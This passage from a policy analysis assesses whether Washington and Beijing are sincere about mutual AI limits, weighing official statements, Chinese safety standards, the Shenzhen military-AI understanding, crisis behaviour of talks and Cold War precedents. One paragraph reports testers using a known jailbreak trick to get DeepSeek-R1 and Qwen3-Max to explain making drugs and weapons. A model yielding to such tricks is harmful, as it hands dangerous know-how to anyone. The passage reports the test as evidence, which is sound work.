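3. Rank the statements by authority. Laws come first, then leaders' speeches, ministry statements, state media and, last, the remarks of advisers.
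4. Compare the statements in their original languages.
5. Check them against budgets, regulations and military guidance.

Ranking a government's statements by authority keeps an observer from comparing a law with an adviser's conference talk and attributing the difference to their audiences. A law binds officials until it is repealed, while an adviser may be speaking only for himself. The ranking is only rough. A president's improvised remark outranks a ministry's written statement, but several offices have usually approved the ministry's text, and it may last longer.

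It also helps to compare what the same speaker says at home and abroad. Contradictions between two officials are a different problem, since they may be evidence of a divided government. People's Daily Online's Japanese-language article *米国の対中発言に矛盾？* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about contradictory American messages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China an unreliable partner a few days after Trump praised it warmly. The spokeswoman replied only that China's own policy was stable.

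Translation can make the same statement look inconsistent. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that their countries should guard against 安全风险 from AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates this as "safety risks", while the English version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses "security risks", as quoted by Rediff (2026). Someone reading only the English might think that the two state outlets disagreed about the danger.

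The last step, checking what a government does, usually matters most because keeping a promise is harder than making one. If a government says that safety comes first, an observer can look for spending on testing, a regulator with the power to delay a release, and orders specifying which decisions commanders must make themselves.

### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

A leader who wants mutual limits on AI may need the support of generals and legislators who distrust the rival. That leader may talk to foreigners about shared dangers and assure the generals that the talks will protect the country's lead. A leader using the talks only to cover a race would do the same.

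A consistent message is also weak evidence, because the same office can write what a government says at home and abroad. Beijing controls China's main newspapers and broadcasters, so agreement between them may show only that editors followed instructions. An American administration has less control over public statements, so contradictions are more common there and should count for less.

The table gives illustrative guesses for a government that talks about restraint abroad. The starting estimate is a 40% chance that the government is sincere. As before, the guess is that 20% of sincere states and 5% of insincere ones would pass a binding rule that delays their own best models.

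| What the government does at home | If sincere | If insincere | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about restraint and passes the rule | 12% | 3% | 4.0 | 73% |
| Talks about winning and passes the rule | 8% | 2% | 4.0 | 73% |
| Talks about restraint and passes no rule | 40% | 45% | 0.89 | 37% |
| Talks about winning and passes no rule | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 35% |

On these guesses, the rule matters far more than the speeches. An observer who knew about the speeches but not the rule would move their estimate from 40% to 42% if the messages matched, and to 38% if they did not.

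A hawkish speech is a worse sign when it rules out any limit. A leader can promise to "stay ahead" and still agree to a limit that binds both sides, but one who says in public "We will never accept a limit" will find it embarrassing to accept one later.

A government that shows more restraint at home than it advertises abroad gives good evidence of sincerity. If it delays one of its own military AI systems without telling foreigners, for example, it gives up an advantage and gains no reputation in return. Such cases are hard to find because the government doesn't publicize them, and an observer who hears of one should check whether the government arranged the leak.

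### China's message and its domestic rules

Xi has told foreign audiences much the same thing for at least a year. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea in 2025, he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules for AI, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. At the White House in September 2026, he called for AI development to stay "always under human control", as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports. In his talks with Trump that day, he also proposed joint work against the misuse of AI and said the two countries should use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. That last remark, from Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), is also a complaint about American technology controls, so Xi would have made it even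 if China were insincere about cooperating.

Chinese officials also receive this message, and Xi evidently doesn't mind his regulators knowing that he worries about losing control of AI. Xinhua published its accounts of both autumn meetings in Chinese, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which must clear chatbots before companies can release them, posted the November account on its website.

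The most competitive domestic statements are older. The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and official language, points to a 2017 government plan that put higher international status first among the benefits of AI. A year later Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. These statements are poor evidence of what Xi would accept in 2026, since his views may have changed as AI improved. A state that sincerely wants limits but races until they are mutual could also have made them.

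#### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for AI safety, national security and cybersecurity, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* might therefore mean that a model will not help someone make a pathogen, that hackers cannot break into it, or that it will not criticise the Party.

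Standards released by the Cyberspace Administration of China in March 2025 list 31 risks for developers to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity and social stability. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. According to the China Media Project, sample questions linked to the standards treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese safety pledges of December 2024 contributed to the standards, so their pledges may be about political control as much as protection from catastrophe.

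The group concedes that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. It also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, who argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use *anquan* for the dangers that worry foreign researchers. The same standard can include a rule against political dissent and a rule against help with weapons, but the rule against dissent is no evidence that the government would accept limits on its most capable models. Before comparing Chinese and American statements, an observer should replace "safety" with the specific risk each covers.

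The standards show that Beijing already has a way to keep a model off the market, since any company that wants to launch one legally must first file it with the CAC and meet its requirements. China could easily accept the present tests even if it were insincere, because they mostly take up companies' time and make their chatbots evasive. But Beijing could use the same process to hold back a model with dangerous abilities.

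#### Whom the safety association serves

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, just before a global AI summit in Paris. Its organisers presented it as China's equivalent of the American and British AI safety institutes. It is a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and its stated purpose was to represent China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. At first its website was only in English. The English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name, which DigiChina translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", reverses them. The order might mean nothing, since Xi often speaks of balancing the two.

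Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the fullest study of CnAISDA. By June 2025 they had found few signs that CnAISDA had a domestic mandate. It did not test advanced models itself, although several of its members did, and it could not impose requirements on developers. They found its leaders' claims of government support credible, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

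A sincere government could have had a practical reason to begin with foreign work. Ten members, including the United States and the European Union, had launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. DigiChina attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of such an institute, so Beijing needed a counterpart before its experts could ask for a seat. But a government that wanted only the seat would have built the same thing. The external focus is therefore weak evidence either way, though it will count more against Beijing the longer the association goes without domestic work.

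The people involved are the better evidence of sincerity. The association gave a platform to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think its experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that a 2025 speech by Xi may reflect their influence. They also think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth. The experts may be sincere even though the government is not, or they may be slowly persuading the government.

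#### What sceptics point to

The China Media Project makes two main arguments against Beijing. One is based on a test in late 2025, when its staff used a simple, well-known trick to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to produce drugs and weapons. OpenAI had blocked that trick long before. The group argues that if the government cared most about catastrophic misuse, its heavily regulated companies should not be behind on such a basic safeguard.

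This is good evidence that Chinese regulators were not giving misuse a high priority, but weaker evidence of whether China would accept mutual limits. Testers can eventually break into American models too, and a government can neglect ordinary misuse while fearing a model that nobody can control.

The other part of the case comes from an official expert interpretation of a new Chinese AI safety framework. According to this document, the framework would help "gain international trust" and so prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. That looks like an admission of a reputational motive, made in advice to a domestic audience rather than in a speech abroad. But an official who sincerely wanted companies to follow a burdensome framework might also tell them it would help their exports. The motive would be clearer if Beijing enforced the framework against a company that sells only in China, because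 a desire for foreign trust would not explain that well.

### Trump's statements for and against guardrails

American statements are easier to collect but harder to reconcile. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The same day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*. Ten days later, Xinhua's Chinese account of his talks with Xi reported him as saying that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it.

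Xinhua may have tidied up Trump's words, but his own posts and remarks also conflict. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that two days later he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", and that he would not be "putting on brakes" or opening up American technology. China can hardly have wanted both to leave AI development alone and to stop it. The second account was useful to Trump, who wanted Americans to see him refusing a rival's demand.

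At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful", according to the American broadcaster VOA. He also told NBC that month that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which cites Reuters.

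A president might attack regulation to keep the support of people who hate it, even if he wanted some limits. He might also praise minimal guardrails while wanting none, because they are too undefined to bind him. But Trump's case differs from the usual suspicion that a government talks about safety to cover a race. He rejected regulation in front of foreign leaders as well as voters, which would be a poor way to build a reputation for restraint.

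Trump's refusals are some evidence against American sincerity. Suppose that 30% of presidents who would accept mutual limits, and 60% of those who would not, would publicly rule out new limits on the day of a summit. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and a 40% estimate of American sincerity falls to 25%. Xi's call for human control gives no comparable reason to raise the estimate for China, since nearly every Chinese leader would make it whatever he intended. Few people in China could reward Xi for rejecting human control, while many American voters and investors might reward Trump for rejecting limits.

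Bessent has been more consistent. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reports that on 15 September he told a House of Representatives committee that the administration was "solving for both innovation and safety", and defended the American lead over China. He then proposed the incident channel to his Chinese counterpart and defended it in public. But he ranks below Trump, and the Los Angeles Times describes an administration divided over whether and how far to regulate AI.

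American conduct is also mixed. Global News reports that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so it was willing to restrict a leading American company. But the government was in a wider dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk. A ban on one disfavoured company is weaker evidence than a rule for all companies. The United States also has a government institute that tests models at home, which CnAISDA lacked in 2025. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singer and colleagues considered its future uncertain.

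### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contains three versions of the agreement that would restrict the armed forces to very different degrees.

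| Bessent's wording | What it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI could advise, but a person would take part in every decision, including the choice of each target |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | AI could act alone in minor actions, such as shooting down a single drone |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | AI could choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation |

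The Chinese account is much less specific. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), by 杨 and 王 of Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's *anquan* risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention weapons or armed forces. It presents human control as Xi's proposal, but lists a plan for developing the wider relationship as something both sides agreed.

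Washington had not published its own account by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

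One explanation is that Xi agreed at the meeting and Beijing chose not to bind its armed forces in writing. Another is that Xi repeated his general line about human control, which covers military AI if taken literally, and the Americans reported it as a specific promise. Some evidence favours the first explanation. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command" of AI. The subject was therefore on the American agenda before the leaders met.

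An episode from September favours the second. After that summit Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence (Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*). The White House then announced that the two countries had agreed to use the term (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Beijing said that it respected the American wording (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, in Arabic). In Xinhua's account of the November meeting, Trump speaks of super intelligence while Xi still says artificial intelligence. American officials had already presented a courtesy as an agreement once that autumn, and they may have done so again in November.

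Bessent's interview is mainly evidence about the United States. A senior American official publicly accepted a limit on American forces, so it would cause some embarrassment if the Pentagon ignored that limit. The interview provides very little evidence about Chinese intentions, because Bessent cannot commit Beijing and Xinhua did not repeat the claim. Even about the United States the evidence is weak, since a later official could choose whichever of the three versions was most convenient.

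Military guidance would be better evidence about both governments. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than Bessent's first version because it leaves open what is appropriate. On the Chinese side, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Involving a person in every decision would work against that aim by slowing decisions down. New orders to either military that named the decisions reserved for people would be much stronger evidence than another interview.

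President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding with Xi in Lima in November 2024. The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. The statement covered only one decision about one kind of weapon, so it was fairly clear what would violate it. Outside observers could be confident that the two sides had agreed to the same thing, but they can't be confident of that about Shenzhen.

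The 2024 statement was poor evidence that either state would accept restraint in AI, because even an insincere state could sign it while giving up almost nothing. It included no inspections, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. The United States had already adopted a policy of human control over its own nuclear weapons in 2022.

A written version of the Shenzhen understanding could reveal more, depending on which of Bessent's wordings it used. The narrowest would require little change, because political leaders already expect to decide when a major operation begins. The broadest would slow both armies in battle and rule out weapons that choose their own targets, so a state that wanted a military lead from AI would have good reason to refuse it.

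## Whether cooperation continues through crises

When relations are calm, a government loses little by attending AI safety talks. After a spying scandal or a military clash, attending can anger legislators and bring hostile headlines and accusations of weakness. A leader who attends anyway shows that the talks, or something connected with them, are worth risking that backlash.

Suppose a sincere state values its AI talks at 10 and an insincere state values them at 4. Each keeps talking as long as the political damage from doing so is less than what it would lose by stopping. If breaking off the talks would also wreck a trade deal worth 8 to each state, the sincere state would lose 18 by stopping and the insincere state would lose 12.

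| Political price of continuing | Who keeps talking if only the AI talks are at stake | Who keeps talking if a trade deal is also at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | Both | Both |
| 7 (moderate crisis) | Only the sincere state | Both |
| 15 (severe crisis) | Neither | Only the sincere state |
| 20 (extreme crisis) | Neither | Neither |

If only the AI talks are at stake, an observer can tell a sincere state from one covering a race by whether it keeps talking through a moderate crisis. If a trade deal depends on the talks, both kinds of state will stay through a moderate crisis to keep the deal, and only a severe crisis will separate them. In an extreme crisis, both will quit. Before drawing conclusions from the talks' survival, an observer therefore has to estimate how hard the crisis made it to continue them and what else the parties would have lost by ending them.

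### Why talks survive or stop for other reasons

Two governments can easily keep a hotline open through a crisis if neither has used it or promised to report anything on it, because their critics have no reason to demand its closure. A useful test of any channel is whether either side did something through it during the crisis that it would not have done otherwise.

An insincere state can also value the talks more than a sincere one does. If the information it collected were worth 14 instead of 4, it would stay in the talks through a crisis that made a sincere state leave. Chow reports that the former American officials who defended the talks on security grounds saw value even in dialogue for its own sake. A government that agreed with them would keep talking through most crises, whatever it thought of mutual limits.

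States that sincerely want to cooperate sometimes suspend cooperation during a crisis. In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing shortly before he was due to leave. The Biden administration wanted the meetings, but it could hardly send him while the balloon dominated the news. Blinken made the trip that June.

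A state may also suspend talks as leverage, hoping the rival will make concessions to resume them. This works only if the rival wants the talks more than the suspending state does, so a government that repeatedly suspends the same talks for leverage probably doesn't value them much. That is some evidence against its sincerity, though a weak state with few other ways to protest might do the same even if it is sincere.

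### What to record

"China suspended talks" is too vague a record to be useful. An observer should note:

- who suspended the talks, and whether that government had caused the crisis or was reacting to it;
- what it suspended first, because a government that wants to protest cheaply will start with whatever it values least;
- whether technical contact went on, for example between engineers, naval officers or the staff of testing institutes, who attract less attention than ministers;
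- how soon the talks resumed, compared with how long the cause of the dispute lasted;
- what the suspending state received for coming back.

The second item needs some care. A government may suspend a valuable channel because suspending a worthless one would make no impression on the rival. If it restores the channel quickly and asks for nothing in return, it probably wanted the channel all along.

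### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 to 1985

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to go through them.

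The meetings continued even when relations were very bad. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales, boycotted the Moscow Olympics and asked the Senate to delay its vote on a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, but the navies kept up their reviews. They met again in 1984, even though a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner the previous September, killing 269 people, and the navies' ships had jostled each other during the search for the wreckage.

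The reviews came closest to a break in 1985, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. The Pentagon cut the social events planned for that year's naval meeting in protest, and the Soviet side postponed its visit, but the navies met later. Both governments kept the rules at sea and the attachés' channel for complaints, even though the shooting gave them an excellent excuse to drop the agreement if they had wanted to.

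Both navies valued the agreement because it made collisions less likely. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or where those ships could sail. The United States was expanding its fleet towards 600 ships in these years, and the Soviet Union was building bigger carriers. An insincere state had as much reason as a sincere one to avoid an accidental battle.

The two governments had also tried to limit their naval forces in the Indian Ocean, holding four rounds of talks beginning in 1977. Unlike the safety rules, which outlasted several crises, these talks ended at the first one. Washington broke them off in early 1978 because of Soviet military support for Ethiopia, a smaller shock than the invasion of Afghanistan.

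The US-China incident channel is much more like the naval agreement than the Indian Ocean talks. If it keeps working through a crisis, such as one in Taiwan, that will be good evidence that both governments fear AI accidents, but only slight evidence that either would accept a cap on training. The naval precedent is still encouraging for the channel itself, because officers who dealt with each other every year ran the agreement with little publicity and without needing a president to intervene.

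### China's suspensions in 2022 and 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August China's Foreign Ministry announced that it was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five other kinds of cooperation. The table shows when five of the eight resumed.

| What China stopped | First contact afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
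| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Talks between defence policy officials | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation against drugs | January 2024 | Nearly 18 months |
| Talks on safety at sea and in the air | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

Pelosi's visit to Taiwan lasted less than a day, and the large Chinese exercises around the island that followed ended within about a week. The military talks took much longer to return, so anger at the visit explains their suspension better than it explains the delay. Other disputes prolonged the suspension, including those over the balloon and American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023. Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted, but Washington refused, and the standoff lasted until Beijing removed Li for its own reasons that October. Biden and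 Xi agreed to restore military talks in November 2023, with no obvious American concession beyond the summit itself.

The talks on safety at sea and in the air are the nearest Chinese equivalent of the American-Soviet naval reviews, and China cancelled them on the first day. Technical contact suffered along with political contact. China gave up this safety channel when it had more use for one, because dangerous encounters were becoming more common. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese pilots in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

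Chinese officers offer an explanation that does not require bad faith. The encounters mostly happen near China's coast, and rules that make them safer also make it easier for American forces to keep coming. In the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, so both gained from the rules. AI accidents look more like the Cold War case, since a model that escapes its operators' control could do damage in either country. The 2022 cancellations are therefore weaker evidence of how China would treat an AI incident channel than their length suggests. But they show that Beijing was willing to go without these military talks for well over a year, even in a crisis. Its defence ministry also declined a call that the Pentagon requested just after American forces shot the balloon down.

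In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it was holding off on further talks about arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had met on these subjects only once in recent years, in November 2023. This time China kept the military talks going. The regional commanders spoke by video in September, and China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific that month.

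The arms sales may explain the timing, but not why Beijing chose that channel. It kept the contacts that reduced the risk of an accident and stopped the one that might have led to limits on its fast-growing nuclear forces. It had a respectable reason to avoid such limits, because the Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 500 warheads in 2023, while the United States had about 3,700. A state that far behind might refuse any limit that froze the gap but accept equal limits later. For AI, the comparable warning sign would be a government suspending talks on training caps over an unrelated quarrel while keeping the incident channel open. Washington's behaviour over the Indian Ocean followed the same pattern.

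### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an agreement between Biden and Xi the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

The talks passed a small test when the Chinese delegation stayed even though the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods the same day. Nothing comparable happened in the following months to break off the dialogue, and Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November. But the AI delegations did not meet again while Biden was president, and the governments did not agree to start afresh until May 2026.

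Neither government publicly called off a second round, which makes the lapse harder to interpret than either of China's suspensions. A second meeting in a quiet month would have been easy to hold, so a refusal would be fairly strong evidence against whoever refused. But an outsider would need to know who proposed dates and who failed to answer, and neither government has published that correspondence. A new American administration with different views on AI also took office eight months after Geneva, which could have ended the dialogue even if both governments had been sincere until then.

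### The chip rule and the Nvidia affair, November 2026

On 8 November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman who is no relation. Myers and Moran (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy*, report an allegation that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security, and that her task was to gather intelligence on him and on American AI chips and to encourage Nvidia to sell its best chips to China. The Chinese government called the allegation unsubstantiated and a smear, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia's directors accepted his resignation on 11 November.

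Five days later the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Suppliers now need permission to sell such chips to any data centre that rents Chinese companies the computing power of about 330 or more of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

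#### The price for Beijing

China had a lot to lose from the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that China would have got nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The rule also broke what the newspaper calls a tacit bargain, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals.

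Beijing protested the US chip restrictions but did not retaliate before the summit. Its Commerce Ministry asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures only if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). When Trump arrived, Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. The Chinese readout called for closer coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips.

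In 2022 and 2024, Beijing stopped military and arms control talks over Taiwan. In November 2026 the dispute was about AI itself, but China still kept AI safety on the agenda. If it had thought the safety talks worthless, it could have suspended them as an obvious and proportionate reply to the rule.

China also had other reasons for restraint. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, the two sides were negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Xi was also hosting the APEC summit and would not have wanted a public quarrel to dominate it. Bo Zhengyuan, a consultant in Shanghai, said before the Trump-Xi summit that neither side had an interest in letting export controls sour it, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. The rule had also not yet had its full effect,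 because data centres already serving Chinese AI companies had 90 days to obtain licences, as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports.

#### The price for Washington

Trump risked looking soft on a country accused of spying on the most valuable part of the American AI industry, and some members of Congress were already calling for tighter chip controls. But he had never treated the affair as a reason to stay away. When the story broke, he called Huang "a fine person" and suggested that Huang might come along to China. Trump said he did not raise the matter with Xi, and Bessent, who had planned to raise it in his own meetings, said afterwards that it had not come up with the Chinese, according to Mint. Because the two governments avoided the subject, they did not find out whether their talks could survive an argument about it.

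The chip rule probably made the trip easier for Trump to defend. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule at once, and in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) he called China "our foremost enemy". Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the Huang affair led to the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for the restrictions for months, while sceptical advisers and Trump's courtship of Xi held them back. Both accounts can be true, if the Huang affair overcame the resistance to Bessent's proposal.

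The delay is evidence that the White House was willing to give up something for good relations with Beijing, at least for a while. But the release just before departure suggests that officials expected Xi to go ahead with the meeting regardless. If they did, the crisis was a milder test of cooperation than the headlines implied.

Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A suspicious Chinese official could conclude that he offers safety cooperation in order to slow China down. But Washington announced the rule openly, which gave Beijing an excuse to leave the talks. That would be an odd choice if Washington were using the talks as cover for a race. A sincere state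 that races until limits are mutual might also restrict a rival's chips, so the rule itself is weak evidence about American sincerity.

#### How hard a test it was

A meeting between two presidents covers trade, Taiwan, Iran and much else, so its survival is weak evidence about AI safety. The AI talks are better evidence. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round, so neither had used the chip rule as a reason to withdraw. But it also reported that officials were preparing the round within their trade consultations. Those were going well enough for a new working group on agriculture to meet in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Cancelling the AI round might have disturbed the trade talks, so the case belongs in the right-hand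 column of the table at the start of this section.

The incident channel was not tested, so it is unknown whether the governments would use it in a crisis. Shortly before the summit, sources familiar with the channel told Daily Sabah that it was not yet working, nearly two months after the two sides had agreed to create it, and that senior officials were relying on direct contact instead. The sources did not explain the delay.

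Suppose that, with so much trade at stake, 90% of sincere states and 80% of insincere ones would have kept the AI round on the calendar. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, which raises a 40% estimate of China's or the United States' sincerity to 43%. If trade had not been involved, the figures might have been 60% and 20%, and the same decision would have raised the estimate to 67%. Under the first pair of guesses, a cancellation in November would have been more informative than the continuation was, because it would have halved the odds of sincerity and lowered the estimate to 25%.

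Part of the pressure soon eased. Nvidia's board voted on 22 November to reinstate Huang after information from government officials convinced it that his return posed no security risk, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). But an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him continued, and the chip dispute got worse. By 4 December, the restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Beijing was warning against a "technological iron curtain" and proposing export controls on some of its own AI tools, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

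Those later weeks tested Beijing harder than the summit did, because the rule had begun to hurt. The clearest test would come if the trade talks collapsed, or succeeded so completely that neither side needed to protect them. If American and Chinese specialists still met to compare how they test models, an observer could be much more confident that the two governments valued the AI talks for their own sake, especially if no summit was approaching.

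## What Cold War assessments of Soviet intentions got right and wrong

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to open their files on the AI talks for decades, so nobody can yet check a judgement about them. The Soviet files are partly open, and several Soviet officials have admitted what they hid, so we can test the four indicators on three cases: a secret weapons programme, a real change of course, and a decade when Moscow accepted some limits while expanding elsewhere. In the tables below, an indicator pointed the right way if it should have moved a careful observer towards what later evidence showed.

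### The secret biological weapons programme

In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling germs as weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials could therefore sign at almost no risk, and they went on to run a secret weapons programme. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes its scope as unparalleled. If 95% of sincere states and 90% of insincere ones would sign such a ban, a signature raises an estimated 40% chance that a state is sincere to only 41%.

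Unverified American restraint did not reassure Soviet officials either. President Richard Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still hiding one.

#### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, and outsiders learned what had happened only slowly.

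| Date | What outsiders learned or concluded |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | The CIA hears émigré rumours of 40 to 60 deaths but finds too little evidence to blame an illegal weapon |
| Early 1980 | After more detailed press reports, analysts recheck satellite images and intercepts from spring 1979. They find roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister |
| March 1980 | American agencies see a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. Moscow blames tainted meat |
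| 1986 to 1988 | Soviet doctors present medical data to foreign scientists in support of the meat story |
| 1992 | Russian President Boris Yeltsin admits that a weapons site caused the outbreak |
| 1994 | An international team publishes evidence that the spores came from the compound |

The American agencies reached the right main conclusion within a year. *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records a partial dissent by the State Department, which agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them. The distinction was sensible, because one accident is weaker evidence of current production than of what was in the building.

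Some of the agencies' reasoning was wrong. People kept dying for nearly two months. Analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed sooner than that, so they supposed the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness.

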